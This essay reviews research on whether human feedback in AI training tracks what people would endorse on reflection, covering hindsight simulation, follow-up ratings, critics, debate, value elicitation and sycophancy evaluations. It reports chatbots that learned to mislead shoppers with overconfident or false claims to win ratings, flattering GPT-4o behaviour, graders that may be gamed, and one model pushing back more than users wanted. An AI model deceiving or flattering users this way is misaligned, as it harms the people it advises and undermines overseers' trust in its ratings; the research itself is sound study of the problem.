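The share of disempowering answers stayed roughly the same as the samples grew. The reward model neither clearly favoured these answers, as the thumbs ratings might suggest it would, nor discouraged them. An average can still be flat when a model strongly favours such answers in some cases and strongly penalises them in others. Similarly, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured agreement on some questions and penalised it on others.

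People also probably would not regret all of these answers. In one example, it is one o'clock and a user who hasn't eaten has a report due at five. He asks the AI to "just decide for me". One answer tells him to stop and eat, take a short break, then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice, but adds that he knows his situation better and asks what sounds more doable. The first answer counted as supporting disempowerment. The reward model scored it 0.84 and the other −0.14. If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry rule, raters would choose the first answer about 73 per cent of the time.

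People who prefer to be told what to do might well be right to. Their preference is a mistake only if they would rather have worked out the answer themselves. A hungry, distracted man who asks for a decision about lunch hasn't given up control of his life, and he would probably still be grateful for the plain instruction that evening. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their labels were noisy, and that Opus sometimes gave different labels to answers with identical advice only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best".

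### Predicting an outcome and seeing it

A more direct way to study regret is to have the same person rate an answer before and after its consequences are known. Liang and colleagues did this to test RLHS, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A user who gives an immediate rating is partly predicting how the advice will turn out, and the researchers call the value she predicts the *foresight value*:

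foresight value = average of U over what the user believes after the conversation.

U is the user's utility, a number for how well things go for her once she acts. The *hindsight value* averages the same quantity over a different picture of the world:

hindsight value = average of U over what a separate simulator predicts.

The simulator's model of the world doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user, so the conversation affects the hindsight value only by changing what the user decides to do.

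Suppose that buying a television with 8K is worth 1 to the shopper, buying one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. A set's listing doesn't give its resolution, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it displays 8K. A confident chatbot convinces her that the chance is 90 per cent, so she buys it. Then

foresight value = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

hindsight value = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4.

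If an honest chatbot had told her the real odds, she would have bought nothing, and both values would have been 0. Training therefore rewards the confident chatbot if it uses foresight and the honest one if it uses hindsight.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related argument about multi-step reasoning tasks. When people judge an unfinished attempt, they imagine where it is likely to lead, but standard training treats their choice as a judgement of only the steps they have seen.

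The simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so they don't reward it for exaggerating. But they can still reward bad advice. For example, if the simulator wrongly treated every cheap television as reliable, training would reward chatbots for recommending cheap televisions.

Liang and colleagues also worked out how much a developer can miss by stopping the simulation too early. They give later events less weight, multiplying the reward at each step by one more factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1. If the simulation runs for N steps, the error in comparing two chatbots is at most

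γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ),

where R is the gap between the best and worst possible reward in a single step. With γ at 0.9 and R at 1, the largest possible difference between two chatbots is 10. Stopping after 10 steps could leave an error of up to 3.1, while stopping after 50 would leave one of less than 0.05.

A shopping chatbot needs only a short simulation because the buyer learns the main fact when she unpacks the box, but advice to open a café would need a much longer one. The calculation also assumes that the user's preferences stay the same, so it does not protect against an assistant that changes them.

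### Training on simulated outcomes

To test the method, Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as shop assistants. Each shop sold three products of one type, such as televisions or dishwashers, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the full list, but the customer had to ask about the features. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated a customer who needed one particular feature.

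For each training example, the simulated customer talked to two shops' chatbots, decided whether to buy something from each, and picked the shop that had given better service. In the conventional version, the customer compared the shops straight after the conversations. In the RLHS version, it first learned whether its purchases had the required feature. The researchers trained the chatbots on 10,000 of these comparisons.

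A language model therefore supplied all the preferences, even in the conventional version. To check whether its choices matched people's, the researchers gave ten of the training scenarios to human participants, with 30 people judging each. The model chose the same shop as the majority in all ten. This is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority in only 90 per cent of scenarios would still match it in all ten about a third of the time.

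Training on simulated customers' immediate comparisons produced a chatbot that they rated highly but that served them badly. In one set of runs with Llama-2-7B, the average rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average utility was −0.71. The researchers scored utility as −1 for a purchase without the required feature, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on whether a cheaper product would have done. At least 71 per cent of the customers must therefore have bought something without the required feature. When customers saw the outcome before making their comparisons, training produced a chatbot with a lower average rating, 0.41, but a higher average utility, 0.18.

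The simulator didn't have to be very good. When the researchers used the small chatbot model as its own simulator, the trained chatbot's utility was still 0.12. Immediate feedback again raised ratings and lowered utility in restaurant recommendations and course advice.

A customer who learns only about her own purchase can still overlook bad advice. In one failure the researchers describe, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The RLHS chatbot recommended a suitable model for $950 and didn't mention another for $770. She bought the $950 model and had nothing to complain about, because the racks adjusted as promised. By the researchers' formula, the purchase scored 770/950, or 0.81, out of a possible 1. Decision theorists would call the missing 0.19 *regret*, their word for any shortfall from the best option. But a customer who never hears about the cheaper dishwasher won't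 feel regret, so the shortfall won't affect her hindsight rating.

### Two hundred shoppers

For the human experiment, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 Americans online. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate comparisons, and the other half used one trained with RLHS. Each participant got a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and learned about the products by choosing questions from a short menu. They then decided whether to buy something and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5.

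Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which the researchers used to measure regret.

| | Trained on immediate comparisons | Trained with RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The chatbots received practically the same immediate ratings, even though most people who bought from one of them wanted to return the product. A shop that compared the chatbots on customer satisfaction at the end of the chat would have had no reason to prefer one over another.

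People who gave the RLHS chatbot higher immediate ratings also tended to have made better purchases, but the researchers found no significant link between ratings and purchase quality for the other chatbot. About 100 people used each chatbot, so a weak link could have gone undetected. Still, it seems that an immediate rating can be a useful guide to an adviser's quality until the adviser is trained to maximize that rating.

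Rating the chatbot twice doesn't seem to lower the score by itself, since the RLHS average hardly changed. But many of those buyers had just received good news, which may have hidden a small decline. A group that rated the chatbot again without learning anything new would have settled the question.

The experiment also made regret unusually easy to produce. Participants learned whether the product was suitable just before they gave the second rating, which made that fact hard to ignore. They typically finished in five minutes, and the purchases were imaginary. The researchers set the requirement, so participants could not discover that they had wanted the wrong thing.

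The task also had a checkable answer. A program could catch a chatbot that falsely claims a product has an 8K display by comparing its claims with the product list, so a developer wouldn't need hindsight ratings. The experiment shows that people can rate an adviser highly because they don't know it has misled them. It doesn't show whether they would later regret flattering advice about a quarrel, like the advice Cheng and colleagues studied, because such advice can't be checked against a list.

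There is less evidence about advice that people live with for longer. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained conversations with AI, neither of which found clear long-term benefits to well-being. This isn't evidence of regret, because people can get no lasting benefit from a conversation and still be glad they had it.

### When good advice turns out badly

Hindsight can also make people judge good advice unfairly. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey had students judge decisions after reading how they turned out. In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a man with a heart condition, although 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. Students thought worse of the decision if the man died than if he recovered, even though the doctor knew the same things in both versions. When asked, students generally agreed that the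 outcome shouldn't count, but it still influenced their judgments.

This *outcome bias* probably did little harm in the shopping experiment, where the chatbot could see each product's features and good advice rarely led to an unsuitable purchase. Luck matters much more in advice about health, money or work, where a chatbot will get some terrible hindsight ratings for recommending a sensible operation and some excellent ones for recommending a foolish investment.

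With enough ratings, good and bad luck partly cancel out. Simulation can help because a developer can generate many possible outcomes of the same advice instead of waiting for one real outcome. But whether this solves the problem depends on what the developer averages.

Suppose a man asks whether to buy medical insurance for a month of climbing. The insurance costs £100, and one climber in ten needs treatment, which costs £5,000 without insurance. Going without would cost him £500 on average, so he should buy it.

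If a simulator generates one outcome for each piece of advice, and a judge picks the one that left the climber better off, the advice to skip insurance will win nine times out of ten. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, that win rate gives the worse advice a reward about 2.2 higher. Simulating more climbers would only make the estimate of the nine-to-one ratio more precise, because counting wins ignores how much worse the losing outcome was.

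Averaging star ratings might not help either. Suppose climbers who are advised to skip insurance give the advice five stars if nothing goes wrong and one star if they get the £5,000 bill. Climbers who are advised to buy insurance give that advice four stars if they never use the insurance and five if they do. The advice to skip insurance then averages 4.6 stars and the advice to buy it averages 4.1. The scale is too short to show that the bill was fifty times the cost of the insurance.

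The sound advice scores higher if the developer averages how much each outcome is worth. Liang and colleagues define hindsight value this way, although they trained their chatbots on comparisons. For risky advice, a developer could instead show the judge all the outcomes together. A judge who saw that nine climbers each saved £100 and one owed £5,000 could evaluate the decision to go without insurance rather than one climber's luck.

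This works only if the simulator estimates the odds correctly. If it estimated the chance of needing treatment at one in a hundred, going without insurance would seem to cost only £50 on average, and the bad advice would look sensible. In the shopping experiments, the simulator only had to determine whether a listed product met a requirement. Estimating how often climbers get hurt is harder, and Liang and colleagues accept that situations with longer, more complicated consequences would need a more elaborate simulation.

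## Can feedback be collected so that it tracks what people would endorse?

Better methods can bring feedback closer to what people would endorse, though nobody has shown that they can make it match fully. A developer can ask users to rate an answer again after acting on it, give raters facts they lacked, or ask people about their values instead of about particular answers. These methods correct different errors, and each can introduce new ones. The published tests are mostly small, and few researchers have trained an assistant with the improved feedback.

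### Rating the same answer twice

If users rate a conversation too early, researchers can ask them to rate it again later. RLHS, the method Liang and colleagues tested on shoppers, simulates what happens after a conversation. A follow-up survey after the real outcome takes longer but doesn't depend on an accurate simulation.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* tried this with a browser extension called BITE, which eight people used for two weeks alongside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a conversation was about one of nine topics, such as shopping, travel or homework, a pop-up asked the user to rate the answer on a five-point scale for qualities such as accuracy and trustworthiness. The extension then checked the emails the user opened in Gmail. If one seemed to be about the same matter, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about hotels, a second pop-up showed the original exchange and asked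 for new ratings.

The extension recorded 182 conversations. Users rated 71 of them twice, 44 hours apart on average.

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

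On average, people's opinions of the answers fell on every measure. Only the drop in trust was statistically significant by the usual standard, a p-value below 0.05, which means that a shift at least that large would occur less than 5 per cent of the time if opinions hadn't really changed. But five independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 23 per cent of the time.

All 29 changes in the clarity ratings were downward, but much of this pattern seems to come from a handful of participants. The p-value was 0.068, which is what this kind of test gives when just four people's averages have moved, all in the same direction. The evidence would be overwhelming if 29 different people had made the changes. More than two-thirds of the conversations were about homework, so the study provides little evidence about advice on money or marriage.

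The interviews are more informative about why people changed their minds. One participant was completely sure of ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy until she told her colleagues about it and one of them pointed out that the policy had been repealed. A delay gave her the chance to learn a fact she had lacked. Another participant raised his ratings of an answer about a school project after reading some papers on the subject. But no comparison group rated the same answer again straight away, so some of the changes may have been ordinary inconsistency.

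### Which answer gets the blame?

A late rating is useful for training only if the developer knows which answer it concerns. BITE compared the words in each email with those in earlier chats, and asked for a second rating if the shared words made up more than half of the distinct words across the two. Suppose a chatbot's answer about a trip uses 300 different words and the hotel's confirmation email uses 60. Even if every word in the email also appeared in the answer, the overlap would be only 60/300, or 20 per cent, and the user would not be asked for a second rating. Short emails would therefore seldom prompt second ratings of long answers, though long answers may be the ones that most need them.

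The researchers acknowledge that the rule can miss related emails. They treat a match as a good moment to ask, without assuming that the chat caused anything. Better matching would help with hotels, but not much with a woman who changes career after a year of asking an assistant for advice. If she regrets the move, the cause could be any of several hundred answers, her friends, or the job market.

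The assistant will also have changed in the meantime. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, so a rating of a year's use would cover several versions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that standard training already relies on a fixed snapshot of preferences, which becomes outdated as users and the world change. Waiting a year for ratings would make that snapshot a year older when training begins.

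### Who is left to ask?

People who dislike a product tend to stop using it, so later surveys miss them. Suppose 50 of an assistant's users would give it five stars and 50 would give it two, an average of 3.5. If 40 of the unhappy users leave, a survey of the remaining 60 will average 4.5, although nobody has changed their mind and the assistant is no better. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, recommends following the same people for six to twelve months to separate this effect from real satisfaction.

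*Living with AI Companions* (2026) did something similar with users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. It surveyed 1,182 people at the start and, about a year later, invited those who had agreed to further contact to answer again. The researchers included people who had given up chatbots in their analysis and counted their use as zero. However, they had recruited only people who had used the service for over a month, so they missed anyone who tried it and quickly left.

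Research has found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being through less time spent with other people. Lower well-being is more serious than a low star rating, but it doesn't measure what users endorse. The causation may also run the other way, if people turn to chatbots because they are already losing touch with their friends.

Waiting also gives the product more time to change what people want, as with the lonely man who came to depend on GPT-4o. OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily, but didn't say there how it would measure that. If the company measured it by whether people keep coming back, it would count his dependence as satisfaction.

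A developer could ask each user at the start what they hope to get from an assistant, then ask later whether they got it. This would show when a user's standards had changed, but not which standards were right.

Asking people for feedback can change the feedback they give. *Constructive Alignment* describes measuring preferences as a way of intervening in them. One BITE participant said that the repeated surveys had made her more aware of how readily the chatbot affirmed her, and she decided not to take its praise too seriously. She may have been right, but the study had made her more suspicious by the time she gave her later ratings.

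Each participant earned between $40 and $100, or roughly $4.50 to $11 per answer rated twice. The method also needs private information about what people did next. BITE kept browsing records on the user's computer and asked permission to share only those from the period between the chat and the email. Most participants were comfortable with this, though three wanted finer control, such as approving each web address separately.

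### Giving raters more to go on

Developers can fix some rating errors without waiting. If a rater can't tell whether an answer about medicine is accurate, the developer can let her look it up, hire a pharmacist, or show her a critique of the answer. These address a lack of facts, which was the main problem for the judges who, without internet access, had to compare persuasive falsehoods with corrections.

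OpenAI researchers tested written critiques in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024). They trained a model to criticise computer code, partly by having people insert mistakes into programs and describe them. Evaluators preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63 per cent of the time when the code contained mistakes that a model had made on its own. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless, but it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer false ones.

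A critic can also mislead a careful rater without saying anything false, for example by listing three real weaknesses of one pension plan and none of the other. A controlled experiment, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023), shows how much this can matter. Judges answered difficult questions about texts they hadn't read, with help from advisers who had. In one version, two advisers argued for opposing answers. In the other, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was correct half the time. In both versions, advisers could reveal short quotations from the text.

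Judges were right 84 per cent of the time when they heard both sides and 74 per cent when they heard one. The advisers were human, so the figures don't measure how well AI critics would do. But a rater who relies on an AI to explain an answer is in much the same position as the judges who heard one side. If a developer also rewards the critic for winning raters over, the critic has the same incentive to sound convincing as the assistant it checks.

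Developers can reduce this risk by showing raters critiques of both answers, preferably written by a model other than the one in training. They could also collect some ratings before raters see the critiques, and show a random group no critiques at all. They can then check whether the critiques lead more people to choose the better answer on questions where it is already known.

Using experts as raters raises a different problem, because a professional qualification doesn't guarantee that they know how an answer would affect the person receiving it. A pharmacist can tell whether a dose is safe, but she has no special knowledge of whether a frightened patient wants the full list of side effects tonight. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that developers might have harm judged by the people it would affect most, partly because those people tend to know more about it.

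### Asking what people care about

Facts alone won't help someone who knows everything relevant but acts on a desire she disowns. To help her, a developer would need to know what she cares about. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) proposed collecting values directly, and tried their method on 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and politics.

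Each participant picked one of three questions that somebody might put to a chatbot. A Christian girl was considering an abortion and wanted to know what to do, a parent had a ten-year-old who wouldn't do his homework, or a user asked what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. The method then had two main steps:

1. **An interview.** GPT-4 asked the participant what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If she answered with a slogan or a rule, it asked what the rule was meant to protect, or about a time when she had made a choice of that kind herself. It then summarised what she paid attention to on a "values card", which she could edit.
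2. **A comparison.** GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Participants read three of these and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If most agreed, the second value ranked above the first in that situation.

A new value counted as wiser than an old one if a person who learned to choose by it no longer needed the old one, because the new value made clear what mattered about the old one or balanced it against something else. For instance, a parent might start out valuing obedience, then decide that he really wanted his son to take responsibility for his own work. This test is close to reflective endorsement, but it applies to values instead of answers.

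The result was a *moral graph* of 85 values joined by 100 of these judgements. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, which passes credit along chains of judgements. If people judge B wiser than A and C wiser than B, C gains from both judgements, even if few people compared C with A.

This can help a value that comes from experience rise in the ranking. The researchers found 60 interviews in which women said they had had or considered an abortion. The value these women expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the ranking as more people's judgements came in, but slipped slightly when the researchers simply counted votes. The example is promising, but it is only one, and it rests on about 13 interviews.

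About 89 per cent of participants felt that the process represented them well. A similar share thought their own value was placed fairly after seeing it beside values that others had judged more and less wise. About 70 per cent said they had learned something about other people's values. These are good results for such divisive questions, but participants gave these ratings right after the process ended.

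The stories are the weakest part, because GPT-4 chose which values to link and wrote each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A reader might agree because the new value is wiser or because the story is well told. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that a convincing story could sway people and that more work is needed to find out how much. One test would be to write equally polished stories for each change and its reverse. If some readers agree that a man grew wiser by moving from obedience to responsibility, and others agree that he grew wiser through the opposite change, the judgements mostly measure GPT-4's storytelling.

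It is also unclear how well the values carry over to new situations. Participants chose values expressed about another question about as often (38.3 per cent of the time) as values expressed about their own question (38.2 per cent). The researchers take this to mean that the values generalise, but it could equally mean that the cards were broad enough to seem wise on almost any question.

A typical participant spent 15 minutes on the process, and the resulting graph covered three questions. The 2024 paper left training a model on the graph to later work. *Full-Stack Alignment*, a 2025 follow-up by Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, still described this family of methods as mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

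### Standards for an assistant's job

A developer could also treat ratings as evidence about a standard, and train the model to meet that standard. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues for this based on what paid raters do. They usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than report what they would want for themselves, much as a vegetarian can tell a good steak knife from a bad one.

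The paper also argues that preferences alone can't determine what an assistant should aim for. If a user merely lacks a fact, the assistant can aim for what she would want if she knew it. But she might take up the piano and gradually come to care more about music than films. Her new preferences would be no better informed than her old ones, so more information wouldn't settle which set the assistant should serve.

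*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that the assistant should instead act as a good assistant would. It would admit that it may not know what a person wants and, when a choice is hard, help them understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It would put the person's values ahead of a passing request, without manipulating those values, and it would consider other people. In the café example, it would explain the risks and leave the decision to the man who has to run the café.

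This fits paid raters better than users who press thumbs-up, since users often do report what they want for themselves. But it still gives the developer a reason not to follow users' ratings in every case. If users reward a false claim that a booking has gone through, the developer can tell that a good assistant wouldn't make that claim, without having to work out what the users truly prefer.

The standard becomes less clear when its parts conflict. When the hungry man asked a chatbot to "just decide for me," a good assistant might have done as he asked or encouraged him to think for himself. The paper leaves society to decide what the ideal is. Raters would still have to apply it, and they could mistake a long answer for a helpful one, as they do now.

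### What developers have written down

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published standards of this kind that reject flattery. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The expanded version of February 2025 asks the assistant to act as a firm sounding board rather than "a sponge that doles out praise", a phrase quoted by The Decoder. It also says that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question or which side they take.

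*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Anthropic's assistant not to flatter users or try to make them return out of compulsion. It accepts that people may rely on Claude, but treats it as important whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection. If someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn programming, Claude can simply write it, but the same answer could serve them badly if they are trying to learn.

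That is almost exactly the standard that an immediate rating fails to measure. But Claude has to guess from a few lines of conversation what the user would endorse, and Anthropic has to judge whether the guess was good. Raters and models can use a written principle to decide what to look for, but it doesn't supply the missing information about the user.

OpenAI also changed how it approves new models after it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. It said it would treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a release, even when live trials look good, and give more weight to what expert testers notice. It also planned an extra phase for interested users to try models early. These volunteers may report problems that users can't describe with a thumbs-down, but they probably like chatbots more than most people do.

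### Do the tests show less flattery?

OpenAI's own figures suggest that training against sycophancy can reduce it. The GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 on a set of test conversations, down from 0.145 for GPT-4o, where lower is better. During training, OpenAI had scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal, which is similar to the penalty that Shapira and colleagues proposed. If similar graders produced the training and test scores, some of the improvement may only reflect the model learning to avoid the kinds of sycophancy those graders can recognise.

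Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models, released in late 2025, scored 70 to 85 per cent lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and the encouragement of delusions. In the tests, one Claude model played the user over dozens of messages, and another graded the replies. Long conversations can reveal flattery that builds up slowly, which a test with one question would miss. But a grader from the same model family may share the blind spots of the model it grades.

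The new models did worse on a harder test, in which Anthropic had them continue real conversations where older models had already behaved sycophantically. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately in 37 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in only 10 per cent. Anthropic explained that it had trained Haiku to push back more, which users could find excessive, and that it had reduced this tendency in Opus.

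Anthropic therefore faced a version of the original problem, since users' complaints about pushback might mean that Haiku was needlessly argumentative or that people dislike hearing that they are wrong. The company could tell which only by checking whether the pushback was justified, and perhaps by asking the same users again later. These models now have successors, so the figures are a better guide to how the tests work than to how today's assistants behave.

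Tests by outsiders are scarcer. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested some of each other's models, and Anthropic reported that all the models it studied, including its own, were sycophantic to some degree, except OpenAI's o3. A competitor is at least less likely than the developer to overlook a fault. Anthropic has also released Petri, its tool for running such tests, so that other researchers can repeat them. Academic work such as that by Cheng and colleagues also compares models with human advisers, which the companies' tests do not.

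A low score still wouldn't prove that an assistant is safe for everyone, because standard sycophancy tests often missed the harmful behaviour that Williams and colleagues had trained into their model. A good test would also involve following some real users for long enough to learn whether the advice served them.

### Who decides what people would endorse?

Every remedy so far gives somebody other than the user more influence over what the assistant does. Critics can reasonably call this *paternalism*, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. If a woman says she likes the warm answer, and a company trains its assistant to give a cooler one because it thinks she would prefer that on reflection, the company has replaced her stated choice with its own guess. That guess may also be wrong, because developers are richer and more technical than most of their users and could easily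 treat their own taste for brisk, independent advice as good judgement.

Basing reflective endorsement on the user's own values doesn't answer this charge. Edelman and colleagues point out that any attempt to clean up preferences relies on judgements from outside them. Somebody has to decide what counts as full information and which circumstances make a choice unreliable. A developer who treats a late-night request for comfort as a lapse, and a sober request for criticism as the real preference, has already judged which one should count.

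One reply is that the company can't avoid influencing people. *Constructive Alignment* argues that systems which structure interaction are never neutral, and training on thumbs-up ratings is a decision to favour whatever pleases people immediately. It also notes that many institutions shape preferences deliberately. Schools try to teach children fairness and self-control, and health campaigns try to make smoking less attractive. These examples show that influence can be legitimate, but both work in the open and answer to the public in ways that a company's training process usually doesn't.

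The charge is also stronger against some changes than others. A shopper who hears that a television lacks 8K can still buy it, so an accurate answer leaves her with more control. An assistant that refuses to comfort a grieving woman until she has considered her own faults takes a decision away from her. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends something closer to the first kind of help, in which assistants inform people's choices and stay agnostic about which is best.

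**User settings** return some control to users. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI pointed to custom instructions and promised a choice of default personalities, since no single default could suit everyone. Anthropic's constitution lets users ask for harsh feedback. A setting also helps someone who disapproves of her own wish for reassurance, because she can turn off flattery before she is tempted by it.

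But a user could use the same setting to ask for constant agreement. It seems fair to let users choose an encouraging tone, but less fair to let them choose to be told false things, particularly if they will later forget that they asked. Many people will never open the settings, so the developer still has to choose a sensible default.

Disclosure helps people judge advice for themselves. Published principles show users what a company is aiming for, though few will read a document as long as the Model Spec. A notice inside the conversation is more likely to reach them, but Cheng and colleagues found that labelling advice as coming from an AI didn't weaken its effect on how people saw a quarrel. A reminder that the assistant has heard only one side might do more, because it gives the user a specific reason to doubt the advice.

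The most direct way to make feedback track what people would endorse is to have users approve the standards an assistant is trained on. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was exploring ways to bring broader, democratic feedback into ChatGPT's default behaviour. The moral graph experiment suggests that people can accept a shared ranking even when it places others' values above their own. An assistant trained this way would sometimes apply standards a user had helped set to refuse what that user wants in the moment.

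Approving a principle is easier than approving its results, though. Nearly everyone would vote for an honest assistant, but some would still rate it lower for honest criticism of their novel. A developer would have to show people how the principle applies in particular conversations, including ones where it goes against them, and let them revise it. An assistant's advice also affects people who don't use it. Users might approve a standard under which it tells a man he needn't apologise to his sister, even though she had no say in that standard.
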